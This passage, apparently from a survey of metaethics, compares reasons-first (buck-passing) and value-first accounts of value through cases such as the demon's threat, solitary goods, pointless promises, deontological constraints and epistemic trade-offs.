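Schroeder thinks the problem isn't special to the buck-passing account, because something like it arises wherever an activity has standards. Lord and Sylvan illustrate this with a Boy Scout called Kenny, who is tying a half hitch. Putting the left end of the rope over the right is the quickest first step, which is a reason of the right kind to do it. If another scout offers him $20 to tie the knot badly, that is a reason of the wrong kind to do so. Similarly, a butler may have to put the knives on the wrong side of the forks to avoid embarrassment, but that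 reason has nothing to do with setting a table properly.

According to Schroeder, the right kind of reasons are those that everyone engaged in an activity has *because* they are engaged in it. Anyone tying a half hitch has a reason to put left over right, but only Kenny has been offered $20. The demon can threaten everybody, but that includes people who admire nobody, so nobody has this reason because they are engaged in admiring. The account therefore correctly counts the threat as the wrong kind of reason.

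It is less clear what reasons people do have because they are admiring something. You tie a knot on purpose, and your purpose explains why the quickest first step matters to you. But people don't usually admire on purpose. Schroeder suggests that admiration goes with something we do on purpose, such as emulating the person we admire, but you can admire a mountaineer without wanting to climb. Lord and Sylvan agree with Nathaniel Sharadin that this part of Schroeder's account fails, and would appeal directly to the standards that belong to each activity.

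They don't think this appeal is circular, because a standard of correctness needn't be normative in any serious sense. Many recipes for *cacio e pepe*, a Roman pasta dish, conflict, and each has its own standard. A bad recipe may give you a right-kind reason to add more cheese, but not a normative reason. That seems true of recipes, but we still have to say what the standard for admiration is. If it is to admire only what is admirable, it uses the property we wanted to explain. If it is to admire only strengths, this is D'Arms's suggestion again.

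Lord and Sylvan also argue that the comparison with knots makes the reasons-first view harder to defend. If some right-kind reasons aren't normative, its defenders have to exclude the wrong kind and also explain which activities have standards that matter, and why. Amusement raises a similar problem about value. You can have the right kind of reason to laugh at slapstick when the joke is that someone keeps making a mistake that is bad for them, but it doesn't follow that the mistake is good. So the buck-passer must also say which pro-attitudes are relevant to goodness.

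A reasons-first philosopher can't answer by saying that the standards that matter are the ones we have normative reason to follow, since which reasons are normative is the question. She can't appeal to value or fittingness without giving up the view. That leaves an explanation in non-normative terms, and Lord and Sylvan consider two:

- If reasons depend on desires, as Schroeder thinks, anyone who wants to do something has a normative reason to follow its standards. But people form beliefs without wanting to engage in believing, and this explanation would also give someone carrying out a ritual killing normative reasons to do it correctly.
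- The standards that matter may be those of activities every agent has to engage in, such as believing and wanting. Lord and Sylvan prefer this explanation, but they admit that someone could apparently be an agent without admiring anybody.

They suggest that admiration may be a central part of moral agency, or that it may reduce to beliefs and desires. On a deliberately simple version of the second suggestion, to admire someone is to believe that she is desirable and to want to emulate her. But then we need to know which reasons to want something make it desirable, and D'Arms's suggestion also had trouble with this question.

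### The value of admiring the demon

A value-first philosopher doesn't have to say that the demon is good, because she doesn't infer value from reasons. She has a problem only if she also tries to explain reasons for attitudes and which attitudes are fitting. In *Value-First Accounts of Reasons and Fit*, Rowland (2022) distinguishes two direct ways of doing so.

One value-first account explains a reason to admire something by the value of that thing. A demon who threatens to harm you unless you admire him has no value of the relevant kind, so his threat isn't a reason to admire him. Like Parfit, a philosopher who takes this view can say that the threat is only a reason to want to admire him. But she also has to explain reasons for belief. You may have excellent evidence that there are 8,294,400 blades of grass on a football pitch, but that fact is neither good nor bad, so its value can't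 explain your reason to believe it.

The second account explains the reason by the value of *having* the attitude. Admiring the demon is valuable because, given his threat, it would save you from torture. Nothing in this explanation makes the threat a worse reason to admire the demon than a brave woman's courage is to admire her. If valuable attitudes are fitting, then it is fitting to admire him, so the value-first account faces a counterpart of the buck-passer's problem.

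The natural fix is to count only the attitude's non-instrumental value. Thomas Hurka and others have argued that it is good in itself to love what is good and to hate what is bad. If so, admiring a kind person is good in itself, while admiring the demon is good only as a means. A value-first philosopher can use this distinction without circularity because her explanation starts with value. However, it doesn't seem good in itself to envy someone enviable or to dread something dreadful, though both can be fitting. And believing the truth about the blades of grass seems to have no value.

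### Standards worth being guided by

Rowland, who has defended the buck-passing account elsewhere, develops an *indirect* value-first account to avoid these problems. It resembles rule consequentialism, which assesses acts by asking which moral code it would be best for people to accept. Rowland's account has two parts:

- For a fact to be a genuinely normative reason for a response is for some standard to count it as a reason for that response, where it is non-instrumentally better *simpliciter* that we be guided by this standard for its own sake.
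- For a response to be fitting is for it to be fitting according to a standard that meets the same condition.

"Better *simpliciter*" means better without qualification, and the comparison is with not being guided by the standard.

Suppose one standard tells us to admire people who are kind and creative, and another tells us to admire people who are powerful and malicious. Being guided by the first involves admiring good things, which on Hurka's view is good in itself. So it really is fitting to admire kind people. On this account, we can also have reasons for beliefs that have no value. Being guided by our evidence may be good in itself, because it involves caring about knowledge, even if a particular belief about grass isn't worth having.

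The original threat no longer makes it fitting to admire the demon, because the benefits of admiring him are instrumental. But the demon can instead threaten to punish everyone unless we are guided by a standard on which evil demons are admirable. Someone who adopts this standard to protect other people appreciates their value, and that appreciation seems good in itself. Rowland seems right to reply that caring about other people may be your motive for adopting the standard, but isn't part of being guided by it. Being guided by the standard is just accepting that evil demons have admirable qualities.

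Rowland admits that the account doesn't define reasons and fittingness in other terms, since each standard already specifies what is a reason and what is fitting. It explains only why some standards have real authority. This is still useful, because it answers the question that Lord and Sylvan raised against the reasons-first view.

But the account may rely on fittingness in another way. The pleasure of a warm bath is good, and it makes sense to want it, but not to admire it. If every pro-attitude towards something good is good in itself, then being guided by a standard that prescribes admiring pleasures seems to be good in itself too, and it would be fitting to admire the pleasure of a bath. We could say that only the *appropriate* pro-attitude towards a good thing is good in itself, but then we need to know what makes an attitude appropriate, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

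Rowland doubts that the indirect account will prove better than its rivals. Fittingness seems to come before value for envy and fear, and the account doesn't yet explain what the varieties of goodness have in common.

### Which side has the harder problem

The problem is worse for reasons-first accounts. If the buck-passer can't exclude the threat, her account of value wrongly implies that the demon is good. She can't avoid this by appealing only to reasons for action, because the demon can demand that you protect the saucer of mud. A value-first philosopher like Maguire, who explains only reasons for action, avoids the problem. Because being tortured would be bad, the threat gives you a reason to make yourself admire the demon if you can, but this doesn't bear on whether he is admirable.

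Value-first philosophers lose much of this advantage if they try to explain every reason for every attitude. They can use value to exclude the threat, but they still have trouble explaining why a brave person merits admiration and a warm bath doesn't. Someone who treats fittingness as basic can simply say that the demon doesn't merit admiration. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider this reply, which they trace to Brentano and Ewing, but they worry that fittingness is at least as hard to understand as value. If we try to explain fittingness, we are likely to say that an attitude is fitting when it matches the value of its object. A value-first philosopher could accept that explanation, but it would be circular for a buck-passer.

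## Goods that give no one a reason, and reasons that rest on no good

The demon's threat seemed to give people a reason to admire something that wasn't good. The buck-passer has the opposite problem if some things are good although nobody has a reason to favour them. A value-first philosopher has a problem if people have reasons to do things that do no good.

### A happy bird and a lonely death

Rowland considers a world that contains a happy bird and no rational beings. The bird's pleasure seems good, but nobody in that world has a reason to want it or be glad about it. Dancy imagines someone with no friends or relatives who dies suddenly, far from any possible help. He thinks this death could be bad even if nobody has a reason to grieve or to respond in any other way.

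Value-first philosophers can accept both examples. Raz held that valuable things give reasons only to agents who can engage with their value, so he would expect value without reasons where there are no such agents. But if the buck-passer is right, there shouldn't be any goodness without reasons.

The obvious reply is that goodness requires only conditional reasons. On Parfit's version of the account, a good thing has features that would give someone reasons to respond positively to it in certain situations. Just as sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, the bird's pleasure can be good even if no one comes across the bird, because anyone who did would have a reason to be glad for it.

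This works for the bird, but Bykvist (2009) argues in *No good fit* that some good states are impossible or irrational to favour because they exclude anyone who could respond to them. Suppose there are happy egrets but no past, present or future agents. If an agent came across the egrets, this state would not obtain, and her reasons would be reasons to favour a different state. Orsi points out in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* that Dancy's example has the same feature. If people had been in a position to know about the death and grieve, it wouldn't have been the same lonely death.

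Bykvist argues against the fitting-attitude account, on which a thing is good if it is fitting to favour it, but his argument applies equally to reasons. He considers the attitudes that "favouring" might refer to. You can't intentionally bring it about that there are happy egrets and never any agents, because you would be an agent. Nor does it make sense to pursue something that nobody could bring about. Being pleased about something usually involves believing that it is so. If the example is changed to there being happy egrets and never any believers, being pleased about it is irrational too, because nobody could sensibly believe it.

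One reply is that only the egrets' happiness is good, which we can favour, and that the absence of agents is neither good nor bad. The whole state would then be good only because it contains something good, and the buck-passing account would apply only to goods that don't get their value from their parts. Bykvist thinks this makes the account too narrow, because we often evaluate lives, outcomes and whole worlds, and it would be odd if good things of these kinds didn't merit our favour. A buck-passer could answer that a whole is good if the reasons to favour its good parts outweigh the reasons to disfavour its bad ones. But this assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which is controversial, and an account of what goodness is shouldn't have to assume it.

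### Favouring the egrets from here

Orsi's better reply is that we can favour the egrets from our own world. You can imagine a world with happy egrets and no agents, and take pleasure in the thought, without believing that the world is actual. Imagining that world doesn't put you in it, so the state you are responding to still contains no agents. You have a reason to favour that state, though no one in the egrets' world does. Anyone who finds the example convincing has presumably imagined the egrets and regarded their situation as good, which already comes close to favouring it. Rowland similarly argues that agents in other worlds have reasons to favour the bird's pleasure.

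Hurtig (2018), in *The fitting attitudes analysis of value*, looks for an example in the actual world, where this reply isn't available. There is almost certainly some important truth that nobody ever believes, doubts or considers. It seems bad that this truth goes unnoticed, but nobody can regret that it does, because they would need some attitude towards that truth. We can regret that some important truths go unnoticed, but Hurtig is asking about a particular one. Perhaps a merely possible person could regret it, but nothing connects such a person with us, so it is unclear what would make her regret concern our world rather than another where the same truth goes unnoticed.

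A buck-passer could say that the unnoticed truth is neutral rather than bad. But on this sort of account, to be neutral is to merit indifference, and Hurtig points out that being indifferent to something is not the same as having no attitude towards it.

She could also reject Hurtig's assumption that you can have a reason for an attitude only if you could have the attitude. Schroeder's surprise party doesn't clearly support her, because the man there can at least go into the next room for some other reason, whereas nobody can regret Hurtig's unnoticed truth for any reason. So the buck-passer would probably do better to say that this truth's going unnoticed is bad only because it is a case of something we *can* regret, namely that important truths go unnoticed. Bykvist rejected a similar reply about the egrets, but it is more attractive here, because it is hard to say what would be bad about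 this case beyond what is bad about all such cases. Hurtig doesn't claim to have refuted the account, only to have shown that its defenders have something difficult to explain.

### How much to care

Even if you have a reason to favour the egrets, we need to know how strong it is, since better things should give stronger reasons. Bykvist argues that the strength of a fitting response also depends on how close you are to what you are responding to. It is fitting to be more pleased by your own child's pleasure than by another child's equal pleasure. It can be fitting to be more upset by a recent tragedy involving a few people than by the Punic Wars. It can also be fitting to be more upset by 100 deaths yesterday than by 101 that could have happened but didn't. But your child's pleasure isn't better, and the Punic Wars were presumably worse than the recent tragedy.

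Stratton-Lake and Rowland propose that only reasons everyone shares count towards goodness, which excludes your special reason to care about your own child. But this restriction doesn't help with the merely possible deaths, because every actual person has more reason to mind the actual ones.

Orsi suggests that we compare things from behind a veil of ignorance, setting aside who we are, what time it is and which world is actual. Bykvist objects that you can't help knowing that a world without anyone to contemplate it isn't your own. If the test is what it would be fitting to feel if you didn't know this, it relies on an impossible situation. Many philosophers think that any claim about what would follow from an impossible situation is trivially true, so even a world of unhappy egrets and no contemplators would count as good. Orsi replies that you only have to treat what you know as irrelevant,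 much as a juror can disregard evidence she has heard. You can then favour a world with many happy egrets and no believers over one with just as many happy egrets and a few unhappy ones, even though only the second could be actual.

This is a good answer, but it matters how we decide what to disregard. If we disregard whatever makes no difference to a thing's value, the account is circular. Orsi lists personal, temporal and modal facts, along with facts about whether you believe the state obtains. A buck-passer can give this list without mentioning value, but she also needs to explain why these are the right facts to disregard.

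### Good reasons and weighty ones

We often say that a reason is good, or better than another. For example, a party's education policy might be a good reason to vote for it, and its health policy a better one. Gregory (2014) argues in *A Very Good Reason To Reject The Buck Passing Account* that this makes the buck-passing account circular.

A "good reason" is good *as* a reason, just as a "good knife" is good as a knife. It needn't be a good thing, since Susan's pain can be a good reason to help her. Gregory thinks this goodness is what philosophers mean by a reason's weight. If weight were something else, everyday English would apparently have no word for a thing we need to know about whenever we make a decision. It would also be hard to explain why you ought to do what the weightiest reasons favour and not what the lightest ones do.

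On a buck-passing account, a good knife is one that people who want a knife have reason to choose, and how good it is depends on the weight of those reasons. If a reason's weight is its goodness as a reason, we have to explain that weight by the weight of further reasons to respond favourably to the original reason. We then have to explain the weight of those further reasons in the same way, and so on for ever.

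This series ends on Schroeder's account of weight. One reason outweighs another if there is more reason to treat it as weightier when deliberating, and we can stop once we find such a reason on one side and none on the other. Gregory replies that there are too few plausible examples of these higher-order reasons. If a billionaire pays you to give more weight to your reason to have curry than to your reason to have pizza, the payment doesn't make your reason to have curry weightier. Schroeder suggests that we have reason to give more weight to agent-neutral reasons. But he also thinks that all the higher-order reasons are agent-neutral, so there would always be another reason to give weight to each of them, and the series wouldn't end.

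Parfit would stop the regress earlier by limiting the account to things that are good without qualification. Gregory finds this arbitrary, because the arguments for the account also seem to apply to being good *as* something. For example, if you want to hire an assassin and hear that Sue can kill without arousing suspicion, being told that she is a good assassin gives you no further reason to hire her.

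A buck-passer can do better by denying that weight is a kind of goodness. Sharpness makes a knife good, but being sharp isn't the same as being a good knife. Similarly, a reason's weight may be what makes it a good reason. Calling the reason good would then mean that its weight gives people making a decision a reason to be guided by it. We can ask how good this second reason is, but that is harmless, because the weight of the first reason doesn't depend on the answer. We can still use "good" to tell each other how weighty a reason is, just as we can use it to recommend a sharp knife. The drawback is that the buck-passer can't explain weight in terms of anything else, but philosophers like Scanlon already say this about being a reason.

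Gregory prefers to explain reasons in terms of goodness. On his view, a reason to do something is a fact that would be good as a basis for doing it, and its weight is how good a basis it would be. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that final value comes first, because being good as a basis is more like being good as a knife than like the goodness of friendship or of relief from pain.

### Pointless promises

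Kiesewetter argues that value-first accounts fail even for reasons for action, where they seem most plausible. He rejects the view, held by Maguire and Raz, that a reason to do something always depends on the value of doing it.

Dancy imagines promising his children that he will tie his right shoelaces before his left on alternate days if they do their homework without fuss. Tying his shoelaces in that order has no value, but the promise seems to give him a reason to do it. Keeping the promise might benefit the children if they found it funny, but a promise can be binding even when keeping it benefits nobody. Kiesewetter imagines promising his children a liquorice stick to avoid a scene on the way to nursery school. He knows they don't like liquorice, but they can still demand that he buy it.

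A value-first philosopher can reply that keeping a promise is itself good, so that promising to do something pointless gives it a point. Kiesewetter agrees that keeping promises is good, but he asks what makes it good. Often it preserves trust or meets people's expectations. But some people are so unreliable that nobody trusts them or expects anything of them, and their promises are still binding. And keeping a promise that somebody extracted by threats, which isn't binding, may also preserve trust. Kiesewetter thinks that only one good-making feature belongs to every case of keeping a binding promise and to no other case, which is that you fulfil the obligation you took on by promising. He then argues as follows:

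1. Keeping a promise is good partly because you have an obligation to keep it.
2. Having an obligation to keep it partly consists in having a reason to keep it.
3. If a reason is part of an obligation, and the obligation helps to explain why something is good, then its being good can't explain the reason.
4. So the goodness of keeping a promise can't explain why you have a reason to keep it.

Denying the second step by separating obligations from reasons wouldn't help much. According to the first step, obligations would still come before the value of fulfilling them, and most value-first philosophers want to explain obligations too.

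So they need to deny the first step and say that keeping a promise is good in its own right, like pleasure. Kiesewetter finds this implausible. He adds that if it were true, you would seem to have a reason to promise to do things you were going to do anyway, so as to keep more promises. This problem doesn't arise if the good is fulfilling your obligations, because that seems to be something to respect rather than to produce in quantity. But a value-first philosopher who isn't a consequentialist can say the same about keeping promises, just as Raz could about friendship. So this argument doesn't show that the value depends on the obligation.

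Holly Smith suggested that breaking a promise is bad but keeping one isn't good. This would also explain why there is no point in making extra promises. But if Dancy breaks his promise to his children by tying his left shoelaces first, nobody may be worse off. If this is bad, it is presumably because he owed it to them to tie the right ones first, which makes the explanation circular again.

### Orders and other people's bicycles

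Suppose a ship's captain orders the sailors to put on their rain gear because she believes it will rain. She is wrong, and the sailors may know more about the weather than she does. Kiesewetter thinks the sailors have a reason to obey as long as the captain has legitimate authority and the order falls within it. There would be little point in having a captain if the sailors first had to work out whether wearing the gear would do any good.

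Even if sailors generally do better by following the captain's orders, obeying a particular order may do no good. Disobedience can weaken a useful practice, but not if nobody notices it. Kiesewetter concludes that if obeying is good in every such case, it is good because the sailors owe the captain obedience, and that this value can't explain their reason to obey.

This is probably the easiest of Kiesewetter's examples to resist. Maguire thought that you have no reason to stop at a stop sign in an empty desert, and someone who agrees could say that a sailor under a clear sky, whom nobody can see, has no reason to obey the captain's order. Kiesewetter would have to disagree about the stop sign or explain why the order gives the sailor a reason when the law doesn't give the driver one.

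His last example is harder to resist. Aaron owns a bicycle, so Bruno has a reason not to use it without Aaron's consent, even if using it this time would do no harm. Nobody chose to create this reason, as people do when they make promises or give orders, so we can't dismiss it by doubting that people can create reasons just by saying so. Leaving the bicycle alone may be good because it respects Aaron's right to it, but the value of respecting that right presupposes the reason, since part of what it is for Aaron to have the right is for others to have an obligation not to use the bicycle without his consent.

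In each of these cases, somebody else controls whether you have the obligation. The children can release their father from his promise, the captain can withdraw her order, and Aaron can lend Bruno the bicycle. Kiesewetter thinks this helps explain why the value of the act doesn't matter. If people can create a reason by choice, they can create a reason to do something pointless.

The comparison also makes it harder to claim that keeping promises is good in its own right. A philosopher who says this will probably have to say the same about obeying legitimate orders and leaving other people's property alone. She then has three basic values, and it seems a coincidence that each appears exactly where somebody has an obligation.

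### What each side has to accept

Act consequentialists often deny that there is any reason to keep a pointless promise, and Kiesewetter admits that his examples won't persuade them. But the same denial is a serious problem for value-first philosophers like Raz, who want to preserve more of ordinary morality.

Value-first theorists could instead explain these reasons indirectly. Perhaps, as Raz suggested, promises are binding because it is valuable to be able to form special bonds with other people. This would explain why even a pointless promise is binding, since the bond would be worth less if it lapsed whenever keeping the promise did no good. Kiesewetter takes this kind of account seriously for promises but doubts it could cover all reasons for action. Your reason to take a tablet for a migraine, for example, doesn't seem to depend on the value of any rule or practice. The only general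 indirect accounts he knows of start from being good *as* something, as Gregory's does.

Rowland's 2022 indirect account is meant to be general. On this account, a promise gives you a reason if it is good in itself for us to be guided by a standard that counts promises as reasons. But we would have to explain why this is better than being guided by a standard that tells people to tie their right shoelaces first, whether or not they have promised to. The natural answer, that promises really do give us reasons, would be circular.

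If no general account works, value might explain some reasons directly and others indirectly or not at all. But then being a reason couldn't consist in a single relation to value, as Maguire's theory says it does. Kiesewetter thinks his examples leave us with either a pluralist view of this kind or a buck-passing account of value.

The examples also cause trouble for some buck-passers. A buck-passer who copies Maguire's theory, and explains reasons for action by reasons to want what the action would promote, can't explain the father's reason any better than Maguire can. If she says instead that any reason to do something makes it good, then tying the right shoelaces first is good just because the father promised to do it. Dancy objected that buck-passing threatens to settle the dispute between consequentialists and their opponents too early, in favour of consequentialism. Olson thinks a somewhat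 different version of this objection has some merit. A buck-passer can avoid both problems if she explains value only by reasons for attitudes and accepts that some reasons for action, such as the reason to keep a promise, don't depend on reasons to want anything.

So the two views' problems aren't equally serious. The reasons-first philosopher has to accept that we have reasons to favour things in worlds we could never belong to, and that we can't explain weight in other terms. She also has to say something slightly awkward about truths that nobody will ever think of. But none of this conflicts with what people ordinarily think they have reason to do. A value-first philosopher who explains reasons by the value of the acts they favour has to deny that pointless promises give us reasons, or else add basic values that happen to match our obligations. An indirect account of promises would require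 smaller concessions, but she could no longer use Maguire's method to calculate the weight of every reason.

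## Duties and beliefs that do not track the best outcome

Keeping a pointless promise does no good, but it usually does no harm either. Other duties seem to require you to let things turn out worse than they could have. Suppose that Ben and Carl are each about to kill an innocent person, and that Ann can stop them only by killing an innocent person herself. Most people think she must not do it, even though two people will then die instead of one. Ann's duty not to kill is an example of a constraint. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, says that some philosophers see constraints as the most conclusive evidence against consequentialism, while others see them as the most conclusive evidence that moral common sense is paradoxical.

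### More than twice as bad

In his later paper on reasons and duty, Schroeder works out what a consequentialist would have to believe about value to agree that Ann must not kill. Suppose value is agent-neutral and the killings by Ben and Carl would each have a badness of 10. If Ann refrains, the total badness is 20. If she kills, hers is the only killing, so refraining leads to the better outcome only if her killing has a badness of more than 20. The three killings can be as similar as we like, except that hers prevents the other two. So a killing that prevents two others must be more than twice as bad, in itself, as an ordinary killing. If Ann must not kill even to prevent ten killings, hers must be more than ten times as bad.

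It doesn't help to say that killings by Ann are especially bad. If Ann must not kill one person to stop Ben from killing two, a killing by Ann must be more than twice as bad as a killing by Ben. But Ben must not kill one person to stop Ann from killing two, so a killing by Ben must also be more than twice as bad as a killing by Ann. Together, these imply that a killing by Ann is more than four times as bad as itself, which is impossible.

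Duties to people close to us lead to a similar problem. Suppose you can either help your own child with her homework or get two other parents, who otherwise wouldn't, to help theirs. Many people would say that you should help your own child. If a parent's help normally has a value of 10, helping your child produces 10 and the alternative produces 20. To get the intuitive verdict, the consequentialist has to say that the help each of the other parents gives is worth less than 5. But their help differs only in that it depends on someone else's choice, so a parent's help would have to lose more than half its value whenever someone else could have prevented it.

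Schroeder calls such claims bizarre, and this seems right about the homework, since the children learn the same fractions either way. The claim about killing is more plausible, and Schroeder notes that Kieran Setiya has defended it. One reason to accept it is that if you heard about Ann's choice, you might hope that she refuses, which would be odd if you thought the outcome would be better if she killed. But the natural explanation of your hope is that it would be wrong for her to kill. If the extra badness of her killing comes from its wrongness, that badness can't also explain why the killing is wrong. A value-first philosopher needs to find something else that makes it worse.

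Maguire says his value-based theory can match any deontologist's verdicts about reasons, because it allows an act to be bad in itself and doesn't limit which acts are bad. But his values are neutral, so to forbid Ann's killing he would apparently need the odd values that Schroeder describes. His allowance for heroic acts doesn't help, because it only permits people to do less than the best, whereas Ann's case requires forbidding the best act.

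### Goodness relative to an agent

Most consequentialists who want to accept constraints give up neutral value instead. Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore have developed a view on which one outcome can be better relative to Ann while another is better relative to Ben. Suppose that, relative to each person, her own killings have a badness of 30 and anybody else's have a badness of 10. Relative to Ann, killing has a total badness of 30 and refraining has 20, so she ought to refrain. The same calculation applies to everybody, and nobody's killings have to be neutrally worse than anybody else's.

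Schroeder objects that relativists about value need many facts to explain what a single fact about reasons can explain. They need one fact about what is worse relative to Ann, another about what is worse relative to Ben, and so on for every agent. On Schroeder's account, killing is forbidden even when it would prevent two other killings, because our reason not to kill outweighs our reason to prevent killings.

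This complaint is weaker than it looks. The relativist can say in one sentence that everyone's own killings are worse relative to them than other people's are. And a reason is a reason *for* somebody, so Schroeder's single comparison also covers separate facts about Ann's reasons and Ben's. He could reply that reasons favour actions such as *not killing*, which is the same action whoever does it, whereas "Ann kills" and "Ben kills" are different outcomes. But people can have different reasons for the same action. If only Ronnie likes dancing, for example, he has a reason to dance that others lack. So the fact that reasons favour actions doesn't explain why everyone has such a strong reason not to kill. Schroeder himself thinks ranking outcomes relative to agents is very much like ranking actions, and calls the appeal to reasons the original way of doing agent-relative teleology.

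*Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker 2013) discusses a case from Frances Kamm in which reasons have a clearer advantage. Suppose that Ann can stop *herself* from killing five people later by killing one person now. All six killings would be hers, so relative to her the totals are 30 if she kills now and 150 if she doesn't, and the theory implies that she should kill. Some relativists respond by making value relative to times as well, so that a killing by Ann now is especially bad relative to Ann now. A reasons-first philosopher doesn't need this addition. She can say that the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to prevent killings, no matter who would commit them or when, but she still hasn't explained why it is stronger.

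It is also unclear what "better relative to Ann" means. Much of consequentialism's appeal comes from the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome, and Portmore argued that relative value lets us keep both this idea and constraints. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues that it doesn't. The difficulty is easiest to see if "best" means "best relative to the speaker". Relative to a bystander, Ann's killing has a badness of only 10, against 20 for the other two. So the bystander has to say that it would be best if Ann killed, but that she isn't permitted to. The relativist can still say that Ann may bring about whatever is best relative to Ann, but that claim is harder to find compelling unless we already know what relative goodness is.

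Maguire thinks that appealing to relative value also means giving up the deepest consequentialist insight, that something can give you a reason even though its value has nothing to do with you. For example, a drowning child gives a passing stranger a reason to help. A relativist could also keep some neutral values, but those values wouldn't explain Ann's constraint.

The constraint would be easy to explain if calling an outcome "worse relative to Ann" meant that Ann has more reason to want to avoid it, but then reasons would come first. Maguire notes that Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism*, takes reasons for desires as fundamental, so a philosopher can accept relative rankings of outcomes without holding the value-first view. A value-first theorist has to explain relative goodness without appealing to reasons, and it isn't obvious how.

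### The value of one's own response

In *The Value of Caring* (2017), a reply to Maguire, Jörg Löschke explains that act consequentialism seems unable to justify partiality to the people we love, because it says that we always have most reason to produce the most impersonal value. In *Agent-Relative Reasons as Second-Order Value Responses* (2020), he tries to explain agent-relative reasons while keeping all value neutral. He proposes that someone who acts on an agent-relative reason responds appropriately to the neutral value of her own appropriate response to some neutral value.

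The homework case shows how this could work. Your child's education is good, as anybody can recognise. Helping her with it is an appropriate response to that good, and is itself good in the same neutral sense. Because the help is yours to give, you can respond to its value by giving it, which nobody else can do. You can't respond in this way to the value of other parents' help, even though it may be just as good. Similarly, sparing an innocent person is an appropriate response to the value of his life, and Ann responds to the value of sparing him by doing it, not by giving it up to get two similar responses from Ben and Carl. This explanation doesn't require any killing to be more than twice as bad as another.

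One might object that this makes Ann's reason too much about herself, when she should be thinking about the person she would kill and not about the value of her own respect for him. Löschke could answer that the value of her response is only a condition that explains why his life gives her such a strong reason to spare him. She doesn't have to think about this condition to act on that reason.

It is harder to say what makes a response "appropriate". If the appropriate response to something good is whichever produces the most value, then two parents' help is better than one's, and Schroeder's arithmetic applies again. If it is the fitting response, or the one we have most reason to give, the account relies on fittingness or reasons as well as value. A value-first philosopher could say instead that each value by its nature calls for certain responses, much as Raz thought that friendship calls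 for loyalty and not for making more friendships. But a reasons-first philosopher will answer that calling for a response just is giving people reasons for it.

*Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* takes the more pessimistic view that if all reasons for action rest on value, there are no agent-relative restrictions. Löschke's account would be a counterexample if it could explain appropriateness in terms of value.

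### One false belief for many true ones

*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* suggests that the value-first view is perhaps even more attractive for belief than for action. It is natural to think that we should base our beliefs on evidence because this helps us reach the truth. Berker argues that many epistemologists accept the view almost without argument, including people who disagree about nearly everything else.

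The simplest version is veritism, which says that true beliefs are good, false beliefs are bad, and nothing else has final epistemic value. The theory has to count both true and false beliefs, because you could get every true belief by believing everything and avoid every false one by believing nothing.

Roderick Firth devised a case that challenges this view, and Berker uses Richard Fumerton's version of it. A scientist has concluded after careful thought that God doesn't exist. A religious organisation will pay for her research only if she believes in God, and she is too bad a liar to pretend. If she gets the money, she will discover many important truths and correct many of her mistakes. Believing in God would therefore seem to give her one false belief and many true ones. Yet if she came to believe in God for this reason, her belief would plainly be unjustified.

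Berker compares this with the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, because they treat one person's loss as if another person's gain could make up for it. He thinks veritists similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. In ethics, nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs between people, such as saving five lives instead of one. But Berker thinks whether a belief is justified never depends on how well it helps us reach the truth about *other* matters. So it is harder for the veritist to accept the uncomfortable verdict than for a consequentialist to say that Ann should kill.

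Veritists could revise their view in several ways to get the right verdict about the scientist. One is to ignore a belief's effects. Another, which Richard Foley's work suggests, is to say that the goal is to have true beliefs and avoid false ones *now*, so that the scientist's later discoveries don't count. Relativists make the same change to deal with Ann's future killings. Berker objects that neither revision has much motivation apart from avoiding the problem. The second also fits badly with the fact that deliberation takes time. Someone who starts to work on a hard question wants to get the right answer eventually, not at that moment.

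He also gives cases that neither revision can handle. Suppose that three claims seem equally plausible, but a friend who knows the subject tells you that exactly one of them is false. You can't work out which, so you go back to believing all three. You should have suspended judgement, but you now have two true beliefs and one false one at the same time. The veritist could say that a false belief is more than twice as bad as a true one is good. But if there are ten claims and nine are true, a false belief has to be more than nine times as bad. If the veritist makes false beliefs infinitely bad, she is back to recommending that we believe nothing.

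In another of his cases, you pull the petals off a daisy and conclude that someone loves you. You are extraordinarily good at introspection, and for every belief you form, you immediately form *n* true beliefs about it, such as that you have it and that you formed it on a sunny afternoon. You then form *n* true beliefs about each of these, and *n* more about each of those. If *n* is 10, your belief about love leads to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 true beliefs. Your belief about love is still unjustified, even though it also helps make these beliefs true, since you can't truly believe that you have a belief unless you have it.

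The most popular reply is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman has done most to develop. Reliabilists ask whether the process that produced a belief generally produces true ones, and most of them count only the beliefs that the process produces directly. This excludes the scientist's discoveries and the beliefs about the daisy. But suppose that whenever you consider a number, you conclude that it isn't prime. You will be correct for 75 of the first 100 whole numbers and for more than 92 per cent of the first million, and your accuracy will keep approaching 100 per cent as the numbers get larger. By the reliabilist's test, your belief that 7 isn't prime could be justified, although it is false and you haven't tried dividing 7 by anything.

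A reliabilist might answer that the relevant process is narrower, such as your way of judging small numbers. This answer handles the case of the number 7, but Berker thinks somebody could construct a similar case however narrowly we describe the processes. He admits that a sufficiently complicated theory might avoid every such case, but asks why anyone would start from a framework that naturally allows trade-offs and then work so hard to remove them.

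### Value without promotion

Berker's answer to that question is to give up teleology, which combines the value-first view with the claim that all value is there to be promoted. A value-first philosopher can keep the first part and give up the second. The second part leads teleologists to say that states of affairs have final value, because you can promote the state of affairs in which Bob exists but you can't promote Bob. Someone who thinks that Bob himself has final value can say that his value requires us to respect him. Berker mentions interpretations on which Kant's ethics rests on a distinctive theory of value, and a value-first philosopher of this kind could explain Ann's constraint by the value of the person she would have to kill.

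She could say something similar about belief. If truth is valuable in a way that calls for following the evidence, the scientist doesn't respond properly to its value by ignoring the evidence to win a grant. Rowland's indirect account gives the same result, because it sets aside the discoveries the grant would pay for as mere effects. Maguire's theory avoids the problem more simply, since it covers only reasons for action.

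Ann's choice and the scientist's belief count mainly against the idea that neutral value gives us reasons only when we can promote it. They also make the value-first view somewhat harder to defend in general, because a philosopher who abandons promotion has to explain why values call for respect, loyalty or attention to evidence without making reasons or fittingness basic. But they don't show that she can't do this, or that reasons come first. Berker's examples of non-teleological theories include Broome's requirements of rationality, such as the requirement not to believe both a claim and its denial, and Broome criticizes the primacy of reasons.

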